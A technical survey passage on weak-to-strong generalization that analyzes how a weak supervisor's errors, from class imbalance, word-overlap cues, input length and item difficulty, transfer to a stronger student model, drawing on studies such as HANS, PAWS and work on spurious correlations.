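If researchers kept all four answers to each SciQ question, only 25% of the items would be correct answers, and a supervisor that rejected every answer would be 75% accurate. A supervisor that mislabels 10% of wrong answers (r0 = 0.1) and 40% of correct answers (r1 = 0.4) would be 82.5% accurate on this data, compared with 75% on balanced data, even though its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones is the same.

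The cutoff stays at 0.8 whatever the class proportions, but fewer items reach it when "yes" is rare. On balanced data, the clear "yes" items in the earlier example had a p of 0.95. The same evidence gives a p of 0.86 when 25% of items are truly "yes", and 0.68 when 10% are. At 10%, the student labels even the clear "yes" items "no". A lean that mislabels only a few borderline items on a balanced benchmark can therefore remove a rare class from the labels entirely.

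A modest false-positive rate also does more harm when a class is rare. In the screening study, the model wrongly accepted about 1,120 irrelevant papers. The published percentages imply that it found 31 of about 34 relevant papers, so only 2.7% of the papers it accepted were relevant. On a small validation set with 39 irrelevant papers, the same model wrongly accepted only two, and the percentages there imply that about 89% of the papers it accepted were relevant.

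Many of the 1,120 irrelevant papers that were wrongly accepted probably resemble relevant ones. If the mistakes were scattered at random among the irrelevant papers, a student trained on these labels could average them out, since the formula gives a cutoff of 0.47. But if the student can pick out a group of similar papers in which most labels are wrong, it will learn to accept the whole group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines imbalance between groups that share a cue, which can do similar damage even when the classes are balanced.

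Uneven class sizes can cause student errors even if the supervisor favors no class. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) analyzes a linear classifier that retrains on its own labels. The classifier adds up weighted features and a constant called the bias. Strong regularization keeps the weights small, which helps the classifier resist wrong labels. But it also makes the bias large relative to the weights, and the classifier may then put most items in one class. With balanced classes the best bias is zero, so this problem does not arise. The result is theoretical, and the teacher and student are the same kind of model.

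### Correcting a lean

When researchers know that the true classes are balanced, they can detect errors concentrated on one class without gold labels by counting the weak labels. A supervisor that mislabels 10% of true "no" items (r0 = 0.1) and 40% of true "yes" items (r1 = 0.4) labels 35% of items "yes" instead of 50%. On 10,000 items, chance would typically move that share by only about half a percentage point.

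An item with a p of 0.5 has a q of (1 + r0 − r1)/2, which on balanced data is also the share of "yes" labels. Moving the student's cutoff from 0.5 to this value, 0.35 in the example, restores the right answers. Natarajan and colleagues reach the same result by weighting the training loss, here by 0.65 for "yes" labels and 0.35 for "no" labels, so that the two kinds of label have equal total weight. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows more generally that a learner can minimize the average of the two classes' error rates without knowing r0 or r1.

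EleutherAI handled skewed predictions inside the confidence loss. Its models processed one item at a time, so it could not split a batch in half. Instead, the loss counted an answer as "yes" if the student's probability was above the median of its 32 most recent predictions. In the four-group example, the median falls between 0.25 and 0.45, so the loss pushes borderline "yes" items toward "yes". A fixed cutoff of 0.5 would push them toward "no" and reinforce the skew.

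The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but EleutherAI considers this weak evidence, with p-values of 0.135 and 0.079 in two tests. The scores are AUCs, so a better cutoff alone would not raise them.

The median works only if the true answer is "yes" for about half of the items. For uneven data, Burns and colleagues recommend setting the share of "yes" labels from the weak model's predictions, but those predictions may lean toward one class. In the screening study, this method would make the student accept about 14% of the papers, when only 0.4% were relevant. Burns and colleagues also saw poor results from confidence losses on highly uneven data.

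Lang, Huang and Li found that a confidence loss lowered PGR on BoolQ from 0.04 to −0.11 with GPT-2 as supervisor, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.33 with Qwen-1.8B. OpenAI's public code leaves BoolQ unbalanced, but class proportions alone cannot explain the failure with GPT-2, because both supervisors labeled the same dataset. GPT-2's weak labels may have leaned more toward one class than Qwen-1.8B's, and counting the "yes" labels from each supervisor would be an easy way to check.

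## Errors that follow words and other surface cues

Counting "yes" labels reveals a supervisor that favors one class on all items, but it can miss a bias that depends on how an item is worded. For example, a supervisor might answer "yes" too often when two sentences share many words and "no" too often when they share few, and still produce exactly 50% "yes" labels. Word overlap is a surface cue, meaning a feature that correlates with a label without determining it.

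As with errors concentrated on one class, the evidence for these errors comes mostly from outside weak-to-strong work, in this case from small language models fine-tuned on correct labels. A weak supervisor gets the same kind of training before it labels anything, so it probably makes similar errors.

### How a model picks up a cue

A model learns to rely on a cue when the cue predicts the label in its training data and is easier to extract than the concept behind the label. It then errs wherever the cue and the label disagree. If they never disagree, as with the phrase "None of the above choices" in OpenAI's version of CosmosQA, the cue causes no errors in that dataset.

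Cues often enter a dataset through the people who write it. For the inference dataset SNLI, crowd workers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found signs that workers often added a negation to make a hypothesis false and often just dropped words from the premise to write a true one. As a result, 8.8% of the true ("entailed") hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. In a balanced yes/no version of the data, "yes" would be right for about 98% of these fully overlapping pairs.

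McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted similar cases in MNLI, a larger inference dataset with 392,702 training pairs. When the premise contained every word of the hypothesis, the hypothesis followed from it in 2,158 pairs and did not follow in 261. Of those exceptions, 133 had a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by also learning to answer "no" whenever only the premise contains a negation. That leaves 128 pairs, or 0.03% of the training data, from which it can learn that word order matters.

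The model may well be capable of learning the real concept. The small model in this study was BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018 that had already done well in other researchers' tests of telling a sentence's subject from its object. But after fine-tuning on MNLI, it labeled "The doctor saw the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer saw the doctor", and it made this error on every pair of the same type. McCoy and colleagues then enlarged the training data by about 8%, adding 30,000 constructed pairs in which word overlap did not predict the label. BERT's accuracy on new pairs of the same types rose to 100%. So the cue errors came largely from training data in which the cue usually matched the label, and a weak supervisor's cue errors should depend on the half of the benchmark it was trained on as well as on its size.

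### A sentence-pair example

Suppose a supervisor has learned to answer "yes" when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis and tends to answer "no" when the two share few words. The premise is "The nurse was thanked by the pilot."

| Hypothesis | All words in the premise? | Gold label | Weak label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot thanked the nurse. | Yes | yes | yes |
| The nurse thanked the pilot. | Yes | no | yes (wrong) |
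| Someone expressed gratitude to a medical worker. | No | yes | no (wrong) |
| The doctor ignored a patient. | No | no | no |

A supervisor that relies on word overlap labels a true "no" as "yes" when overlap is high and a true "yes" as "no" when it is low. It also accepts "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as paraphrases because they have the same words, although their meanings differ.

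Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, half of them true "yes" items. In 2,000 pairs the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and 1,600 of these are true "yes" items. The supervisor labels all 2,000 "yes", which makes 400 errors. Among the other 8,000 pairs, it labels 400 of the 3,400 true "yes" items "no" and makes no other mistakes. The supervisor is 92% accurate, but it mislabels 8% of each class and half of its labels are "yes", so checks for a lean toward one class would not detect the problem.

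If the student cannot predict which low-overlap items the supervisor rejects, those errors average out, since only 12% of the labels on such items are wrong, but the errors on high-overlap pairs do not. The true rule matches 9,200 of the weak labels, while the rule "yes if all the words match, otherwise the true answer" matches 9,600. A student that learns the second rule is 96% accurate and wrong only on the 400 pairs with reversed meaning. If the ceiling is 100%, its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

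Understanding the sentences better does not by itself protect the student. A student that can tell reversed sentences from faithful ones is still trained to answer "yes" to every reversed one. A student that can't tell them apart also answers "yes", because that is the true answer for 80% of the group. Stopping training early could protect the student, because the 400 exceptions are only 4% of the data. A student that already represents who did what to whom may fit the other labels with the true rule before it learns the exception.

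### Tests that separate the cue from the label

On ordinary test data, a model that relies on a surface cue can have nearly the same accuracy as a model that understands the sentences. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that each fit one of three cues. In the first group, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In the second, the hypothesis is also an unbroken string of words from the premise, as with "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In the third, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as with "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept". Within each group, half of the hypotheses follow from the premise and half do not.

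BERT was 84% accurate on the MNLI test set. On HANS, it was almost always right when the cue gave the right answer and almost always wrong when it did not. McCoy and colleagues also trained a version with "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into one "no" class, the same conversion that Burns and colleagues apply to ANLI:

| Cue in HANS | Three labels: cue right | Three labels: cue wrong | Yes/no labels: cue right | Yes/no labels: cue wrong |
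|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 95% | 16% | 98% | 4% |
| Unbroken string | 99% | 4% | 100% | 2% |
| Grammatical unit | 98% | 16% | 99% | 20% |

Human errors had a different pattern, as crowd workers labeled 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others correctly. The pairs where the cue fails are therefore not simply harder to read.

These error rates don't apply directly to weak labels. In HANS the cue fails half the time by design, but a weak supervisor labels data from the same benchmark it trained on, where the cue usually works. If BERT had labeled every fully overlapping MNLI pair "yes", it would have made only 261 errors, less than 0.1% of the dataset. Its overall error rate was 16%, so complete overlap explains very little of a small model's error on MNLI. High but incomplete overlap covers more pairs, and other cues also contribute.

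One such cue is the wording of the hypothesis alone. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that never saw the premise. It labeled 67% of SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common class. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 54% and 52%, compared with about 35%. Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment in SNLI. The length of the hypothesis also helped predict some labels.

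They then divided each test set into easy items, which this classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models, which did see the premise, mislabeled 7% of the easy SNLI items and 27% of the hard ones. On MNLI the rates were 12% and 36%. In this slice check, the errors clearly cluster in the hard items. However, some of those items may be difficult for reasons unrelated to giveaway words, and none of the three models was a pretrained language model.

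These giveaways persist in newer data and models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that reads only the hypothesis. That model's average confidence was 0.84 for contradictions and 0.58 for entailments. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, which suggests that language models share some writing patterns.

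Inserting a cue into the data gives more control than searching for an existing one. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews. They added it to no one-star reviews, 25% of two-star reviews, and so on up to all five-star reviews. BERT fine-tuned on this data had 63% accuracy on test reviews with the same pattern and 36% on reviews with the pattern reversed. On a four-way emotion task with the same kind of inserted word, accuracy fell from 91% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common classes.

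BERT also learned less obvious cues. When Zhou and colleagues tied formal or casual style to the emotion label, accuracy dropped from 89% to 30% once the link was reversed. When they combined reviews of a beer's mouthfeel with unrelated reviews of its aroma that had the same rating, the drop was smaller, from 91% to 70%. These cues are much stronger than most natural ones, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about ordinary datasets. But the results show that BERT can pick up cues that no list of suspicious words would include.

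Supervisors with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how much they rely on a cue. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), fine-tuned BERT models with similar scores on the MNLI development set ranged from 5% to 55% accuracy on HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer. A weak-to-strong experiment that trains one supervisor gets one model from this range, and the accuracy of the model's labels does not show where in the range it falls.

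### Reliance on cues and model size

Weak-to-strong experiments pair a smaller model with a larger one, so it matters whether the larger one relies less on surface cues. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared the base and large versions of three pretrained models. They fine-tuned each version six times and reported medians after one and six passes through the training data. The test items all had high word overlap, and the table gives accuracy on those where overlap points to the wrong answer.

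| Task | Model | Passes | Base version | Large version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (HANS) | BERT | 1 | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Inference (HANS) | BERT | 6 | 43.5% | 68.0% |
| Inference (HANS) | RoBERTa | 1 | 9.7% | 81.4% |
| Inference (HANS) | RoBERTa | 6 | 76.8% | 92.4% |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | RoBERTa | 1 | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | RoBERTa | 6 | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | ELECTRA | 1 | 17.5% | 23.9% |
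| Paraphrase (PAWS) | ELECTRA | 6 | 35.1% | 42.0% |
| Can the text answer the question? | ELECTRA | 1 | 53.7% | 71.4% |
| Can the text answer the question? | ELECTRA | 6 | 54.6% | 72.3% |

The large version did better in every row, but on paraphrases the gains were small and no model reached 50%. Longer training also helped on inference and paraphrases. Burns and colleagues train their supervisors for two passes, which is closer to the early stage, when small models rely on word overlap most. Ordinary validation accuracy showed almost none of this. After one pass, RoBERTa's large version beat its base version by only two points on standard inference data, but by 72 points on the HANS pairs where relying on word overlap gives the wrong label.

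Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from rare groups of training examples, such as the few pairs that contradict the word-overlap cue. If so, weak supervision may reduce this advantage. Their large model trained on gold labels, so the rare counterexamples had correct labels. A weak supervisor that relies on word overlap would mislabel most of them, leaving the student few or no correctly labeled ones to learn from. The student would have to rely on its pretraining and the other labels to get such pairs right. This is an inference that no experiment on real weak labels seems to have tested.

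Newer results on size are mixed. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, and concluded that a larger model is not reliably more robust to planted cues. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) found, contrary to Bandel and colleagues, that larger models were more likely to exploit a shortcut in the examples in their prompt, even when it appeared only once. Those tests involved no fine-tuning, so they are better evidence of how quickly a large model can pick up a pattern than of which pattern a student will prefer after training. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that large language models in prompted tests still tend to infer that a premise entails a hypothesis when their word strings match.

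Recent evidence indicates that the internal features of current language models still carry the overlap cue. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes its meaning. They checked at each layer whether the original's internal representation was closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the distractor was often closer. The problem was smaller in deeper layers and after instruction tuning, but it remained. Two models trained to judge similarity of meaning handled changed names almost perfectly but struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as who did what to whom. The study measured representations rather than labels, but its results suggest that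 current students could learn to copy a supervisor's overlap errors.

### Datasets built to defeat cues

Some weak-to-strong benchmarks contain fewer of these cues by design, including PAWS and ANLI, which Burns and colleagues used. The sentence pairs in PAWS were made by word swapping and back-translation, then filtered by hand, and both the paraphrases and the non-paraphrases have high word overlap. A supervisor trained on half of PAWS gains little from overlap, so its errors on the other half should mostly have other causes. The low PAWS scores in the table above are consistent with this, because Bandel and colleagues trained those models on Quora question pairs and used PAWS only as a test.

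ANLI's annotators wrote examples over several rounds, trying each time to fool a trained model. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists such multi-round annotation, along with filtering examples against a model, among the ways to avoid giveaways in the hypothesis, but notes that it takes more time and money. PAWS and ANLI may still contain cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" creates a new cue, because it leaves the word mostly in the other two classes. Most weak-to-strong benchmarks did not go through procedures like those used for PAWS and ANLI, so findings on these two datasets may understate cue errors elsewhere.

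### When supervisor and student see different shares of exceptions

So far the supervisor and the student have worked on two halves of one dataset, so a cue fails equally often in both. In practice, the student's data may come from another source. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, September 2025, accepted at ICLR 2026) examines this case. It divides the data into a majority group, in which a cue and the label go together, and a minority group, in which they do not. Its running example is telling cows from camels, where cows usually appear on pasture and camels in desert.

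Let a be the minority group's share in the supervisor's labeled data, u its share in the data that the student trains on, and t its share in the test data. The theory covers linear regression on fixed features. Both models can represent the truth exactly, and their errors come from noise in the gold labels and a limited number of them. In the simplest case, the supervisor and the student encode the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. The squared errors, beyond the part that no model could avoid, are then

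supervisor: c × [k + m(t − a)²]

student: c × [1 + m(u − a)²]

Here c grows with the noise in the gold labels and shrinks as their number grows. The number k, which is at least 2, is larger when the supervisor's features describe the groups in a more complicated way. The number m measures how far apart the two groups lie in those features. The student's gain is the difference:

gain = c × [k − 1 + m(t − a)² − m(u − a)²]

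The student's gain shrinks with the squared difference between u and a. Take k = 2 and m = 10, with a balanced test set (t = 0.5). The gains, in units of c, are:

| Minority share in the supervisor's data (a) | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When the supervisor is trained on balanced data and the student on data with few exceptions to a spurious cue, the student does worse than its supervisor. When the supervisor saw few exceptions, balancing the student's data reduces the student's gain, which is surprising because balancing is a standard remedy for spurious cues. This happens because the supervisor's errors partly cancel on the mix of groups it trained on, much as a straight line fitted to noisy points is most accurate near the middle of the points. On a different mix the errors cancel less, and in this simplest case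 the student learns the errors that remain.

When the two models encode the groups in similar ways, the student gains less, and the best u can differ from a. Liu, Dong and Lei show that weak-to-strong training can fail even with unrelated features and unlimited student data. With a = 0.4, u = 0.1 and a balanced test set, the student does worse than its supervisor whenever m exceeds 12.5 × (k − 1). When u = a and the student has enough data, it always does at least as well as the supervisor.

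### Experiments on images

The experiments use four image datasets. Background correlates with bird type in Waterbirds and with the object in ImageNet-9, while gender correlates with age in BFFHQ. In BG-COCO, which Liu, Dong and Lei built, cats mostly appear in indoor scenes and dogs in outdoor ones. They froze five pretrained vision models and trained only a final classification layer on each, which gave ten supervisor–student pairs per dataset. They then varied the minority share in the student's data and measured how many points of test accuracy the student gained over its supervisor.

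| Dataset | Minority share in the original training data | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose gain rose with u | Imbalanced supervisor: pairs whose gain fell as u rose to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The direction matched the theory in 36 of 40 cases for balanced supervisors and 32 of 40 for imbalanced ones. These are not 40 independent tests, because the ten pairs reuse the same five models, and some datasets allowed only a limited range of u (up to 23% for BFFHQ with a balanced supervisor). Accuracy on the worst-served group followed the same pattern in 29 of 30 and 22 of 30 cases, respectively. The evidence is therefore weaker for the surprising half of the prediction, that a biased supervisor does best with equally biased student data.

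Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group each item belongs to. They train the student on the weak labels, keep only the items on which it is most confident (between 20% and 100% of the data, depending on the setting), and train it again on those items with the same weak labels. The second round uses a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less than cross-entropy does, so a wrong label has less influence on the student.

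The remedy beat plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. Relative to the plain student's accuracy, it raised accuracy by an average of 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose by 21%, and the remedy also did better than the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. When the supervisor was imbalanced and the student's data balanced, choosing the confident subset added 2.7 to 5.1 points of accuracy, and the gentler loss added at most 1.

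In that setting, the confident items came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct weak labels. Retraining on them moves u back toward a, which is better under the theory, but the remedy works by discarding the exceptions. Liu, Dong and Lei chose its two settings, the share of items to keep and the strength of the loss, by grid search. Where they needed validation data, they set aside part of the balanced, correctly labeled test split. A researcher with only weak labels could not tune the remedy that way.

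### How far the result carries to text

The algebra applies to text as well as images. For sentence pairs, the minority group would be the pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, plus any pairs that break the pattern in the other direction. In the standard language experiments, though, the supervisor and the student get random halves of one benchmark, so u is about equal to a, and the theory implies a gain whatever the cue. The test data usually come from the same benchmark, so t is also about equal to a, and every term that involves the cue vanishes. The effect that Liu, Dong and Lei describe would therefore not show up in a standard test score, only on a test set such as HANS, where the cue fails half the time.

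The theory fits language models less well in its account of the supervisor's errors. It assumes the supervisor would learn the truth from enough gold labels, but BERT trained on 392,702 labeled pairs and still failed on 84% of the HANS items in which the words matched and the meaning did not. Errors like these look more like a learned rule than noise from a small sample, so the earlier 10,000-pair example describes them better. In that example, matching the student's data to the supervisor's gives no protection, because the rule applies in both halves.

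Two features of the experiments may also make the student's gain larger than it would be with language models. Liu, Dong and Lei train only a final layer on frozen features, while the language experiments usually fine-tune the whole model, which leaves the student freer to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Their vision models also differ in architecture and pretraining, and the theory links larger gains to such differences. Language models are trained more similarly, and Rizwan and colleagues found that word overlap influenced every family they tested. A language model supervisor and student may therefore encode this cue in similar ways, which would make the gain smaller.

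Retraining the student on the examples it labels confidently could also fail on text. It helps when the student is unsure about the exceptions and confident about the rest. If the student has already copied an overlap rule, it may be just as confident on the reversed sentences, and retraining would keep the wrong labels. Checking a sample of the confident subset against gold labels would show whether this has happened.

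Researchers could run the same experiment on text using Zhou and colleagues' planted words. They could insert "honestly" into 90% of the positive and 10% of the negative reviews that the supervisor trains on, then vary the proportions in the student's reviews while keeping the total number of reviews fixed. With a test set in which the word is equally common in both classes, the theory implies that the student's gain should be largest when the student's proportions are close to the supervisor's. If the gain instead rises steadily as the student's data become balanced, the result from images does not hold for text.

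## Errors on long inputs and on hard items

Sentence pairs with reversed roles, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", are short and easy for people but hard for a small model like BERT. A science question with a supporting paragraph is a long input, but it can be easy for a small model, which may only have to find the answer in the text.

The student can detect an item's length, so it could learn a rule that depends on length. Difficulty for a small model determines where the supervisor errs, but nobody can tell how hard an item is for a small model just by reading it. Difficulty for people matters mostly because weak-to-strong experiments are an analogy for people supervising stronger models.

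### Ratings by people, by GPT-4 and by small models

Chess puzzles on lichess.org have difficulty ratings based on human attempts. Each attempt counts as a game between the person and the puzzle, and both receive an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players. A 400-point difference means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated side, so a player rated 1,200 should solve about 1% of puzzles rated 2,000. Burns and colleagues warn that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. The rating also covers the whole solution, while their models predict only the first move.

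The inputs also differ, since a person sees the board while the model gets the list of moves and must work out the position. A simple puzzle late in a long game could be hard for a small model. Burns and colleagues print two sample puzzles, one rated 695 that arises on move 22 and one rated 2,253 that arises on move 42. Comparing puzzles with the same rating at different move numbers would separate the effect of length from that of difficulty for people.

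Most language datasets have no difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of items and pick the easier question. They converted these comparisons into Elo ratings and checked the ratings against a weak model's confidence and, where available, human difficulty levels. The three measures agreed better on reasoning tasks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, than on some natural language tasks.

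GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder. Burns and colleagues suggest that some of these questions may be easy for smaller models because they provide more context. They noticed this when reading samples and give no error rates by length.

In a preliminary experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on gold labels for the 30% or 50% of items that GPT-4 rated easiest and tested them on harder ones. Accuracy rose more steeply with model size than in the main weak-to-strong experiments. They caution that noise in the ratings may have made the test too easy. If GPT-4's ratings partly reflect length, some of the "hard" items may also have been long but not hard for the models.

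### How length can cause errors or prevent them

Long inputs can cause errors through truncation. If a model reads at most 512 tokens and the question follows a 600-token passage, cutting off the end removes the question, and the model has to guess. OpenAI's code avoids this by discarding the longest inputs, so experiments that use it don't test how a supervisor would handle those inputs.

Long inputs can also place the evidence far from the question or spread it over several sentences. If a small model finds each necessary fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all of them 73% of the time when an item requires three facts and 59% of the time when it requires five. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy on yes/no items is about 86% with three facts and 80% with five. Length matters in this calculation only because longer passages tend to require more facts.

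A passage can also prevent errors by supplying an answer that the small model does not know. If a dataset contains both long items that state the answer and long items that require combining facts, the two effects can cancel. Suppose a supervisor is wrong on 30% of all items, and 2,000 of the items are long. If half of the long items state the answer and have a 10% error rate, and the other half require combining facts and have a 50% error rate, the long items contain 600 errors, which is also a 30% rate. Counting errors by length alone would reveal neither effect. Researchers should therefore count errors separately for each dataset and, where possible, for items with and without a passage.

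Burns and colleagues built an artificial label set with wrong labels on the longest prompts, but it does not show how often real supervisors err on long prompts.

### SciQ with and without its passage

SciQ allows a cleaner test because researchers can pose the same questions with or without a passage. It is a crowdsourced set of four-choice science questions, most with a supporting paragraph, according to the documentation of the model evaluation toolkit EvalScope. Burns and colleagues seem to have left the paragraph out, because the SciQ instruction in their prompting experiments mentions only a question and an answer, while those for the reading datasets CosmosQA and QuAIL also mention a context.

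EleutherAI tested SciQ with and without the passage and plotted the results without printing the values. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive for both versions. The passage did not make the task trivial, since neither version was among the four datasets on which all three models were nearly perfect.

Including a passage probably changes the kind of errors the supervisor makes as well as the number. Without a passage, the supervisor errs mostly where it lacks knowledge. A larger student may have learned the answers in pretraining and have no easy way to predict the supervisor's wrong guesses. With a passage, the supervisor can check whether the proposed answer appears in the text, so it will tend to accept wrong answers that appear there and reject right answers that the passage words differently. The student can also detect this word matching, so it could learn to copy these errors.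 Adding the passage might therefore raise the supervisor's accuracy while lowering the PGR.

The results of Lang, Huang and Li are compatible with this, since their students recovered much more of the gap on SciQ than on BoolQ and CosmosQA, where every question comes with a passage. But those datasets also differ in other ways. EleutherAI's pair of runs uses the same questions in both, so it is a better test if it is scored by accuracy as well as AUC and the wrong labels are sorted by whether the proposed answer appears in the passage.

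Some SciQ questions have no supporting paragraph, so even in the version with passages, the supervisor must answer some of the shortest inputs from memory. Its error rate could therefore be highest on short inputs, the opposite of what one would expect from GPT-4's ratings.

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), help from an auxiliary model raised the weak models' accuracy on SciQ by more than 7%. Accuracy improved significantly in four of five subjects, most notably in chemistry, and the students trained on the resulting labels also improved. The paper attributes much of the improvement to the auxiliary model's knowledge. This suggests that many SciQ errors come from missing facts and that outside help does not remove them evenly across subjects. The experiment does not directly test the effect of passages, because an auxiliary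 model can also give wrong or persuasive advice.

Filtering is another way to deal with questions that a supervisor finds hard, but it removes some of the questions along with their bad labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tests a two-stage remedy. It first discards questions with doubtful weak labels, then has the trained student answer the discarded questions and puts back those it answers confidently. On SciQ, with Qwen-1.8B as supervisor (83.8% accurate), the results were:

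| Student | Plain training | After filtering | After putting questions back | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 87.3% | 87.7% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 88.6% | 89.4% | 89.7% | 93.5% |

Accuracy rises at every step, but restoring questions adds only 0.2 and 0.3 points. On a test set of 1,000 items, accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about one point, so these gains are weak evidence that the discarded questions were useful.

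### Difficulty defined by model size

Burns and colleagues also define difficulty using the models themselves. They train models of several sizes on gold labels and test them on held-out items. An item's difficulty is the smallest size from which that model and all larger ones get the item right. Their example has four models, W1 to W4, in order of size. If W1, W3 and W4 answer correctly and W2 does not, the item's difficulty is the size of W3, because W1's right answer does not count once a larger model fails. The first row below is this example, and the others show how the rule treats different patterns:

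| W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | right | right | W3 |
| right | right | right | right | W1 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | right | W4 |
| right | right | right | wrong | beyond all four |

In a yes/no task, a model that cannot solve an item still has a 50% chance of guessing right, so some items look easier than they are. If only W4 can solve an item and the other three guess independently, the item gets the correct rating half the time, W3's size a quarter of the time, and W2's and W1's sizes an eighth of the time each.

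The definition also creates a pattern that researchers could mistake for evidence that errors concentrate on hard items. A model never errs on items rated at or below its own size, because an item gets that rating only if the model answered it correctly. Even if all four models made random errors, W2 would have an error rate of 0% on items rated W1 or W2 and 100% on items rated W3. To test whether a supervisor's errors concentrate on hard items, researchers need to rate difficulty with other models, such as a different model family or the same small model trained with other random seeds.

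### What nested errors would mean

If difficulty worked like a single scale, errors would be nested, meaning that all smaller models would also mislabel every item a large model mislabeled. Suppose a small model mislabels 300 of 1,000 items and a large model mislabels 100. The two models would share 100 errors if the errors were nested, and about 30 if they were independent. An overlap well above 30 would show that the small model's errors are concentrated on particular items.

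Nested errors also limit what the large model can learn from weak labels. The small model is wrong wherever the large model is, so its labels can only bring out what the large model already knows. If the errors were independent, the small model would be right on about 70 of the large model's 100 errors, and its labels might correct some of them.

A larger model's errors are not always a subset of a smaller model's. Burns and colleagues mention datasets on which larger models do worse even after training on gold labels, so on those datasets the larger model must get some items wrong that a smaller one gets right.

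Even if the supervisor's errors are perfectly nested, whether the student copies them also depends on how often the supervisor is right on the items that look hard to the student. The table below describes three supervisors that each label 10,000 balanced yes/no items with 70% accuracy. Each is always right on easy items, and the student can tell easy items from hard ones.

| Hard items | Supervisor's accuracy on them | Labels that match the true rule | Labels that match "true answer if easy, opposite if hard" |
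|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 60% | 7,000 | 5,500 |
| 6,000 | 50% | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 4,000 | 25% | 7,000 | 9,000 |

If the supervisor labels 60% of hard items correctly, its errors average out. If it labels only 25% correctly, the student that best fits the labels learns to give the opposite of the correct answer on hard items. That student is right on only 6,000 of the 10,000 items, fewer than its supervisor. At exactly 50%, the labels on hard items contain no information, and the student's answers to them depend on what it learns from the easy ones.

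Hard items are most dangerous when a misleading cue points small models to the wrong answer. Such a cue can push accuracy far below 50%, as with BERT on sentence pairs whose words match but whose meanings differ. A supervisor that only lacks knowledge should have accuracy near 50%. Calibrated soft labels make this case safer still, because they barely affect the student when the supervisor is guessing.

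### Training only on easy items

Burns and colleagues tested how well a model can learn hard items from easy ones. They used only gold labels, so the experiments isolate the effect of missing information about hard items from the effect of wrong labels.

On language datasets, they set a difficulty cutoff and trained a model only on the training items at or below it. They sampled the same number of items at each cutoff, so that only difficulty varied. Accuracy on the full test set generally rose as they let in harder items, so leaving these out tends to lower accuracy even when every label is right. But large models often did well after training on easy items alone, which is encouraging for the 50% case, where the student must extend what it learned from easy items to the hard ones.

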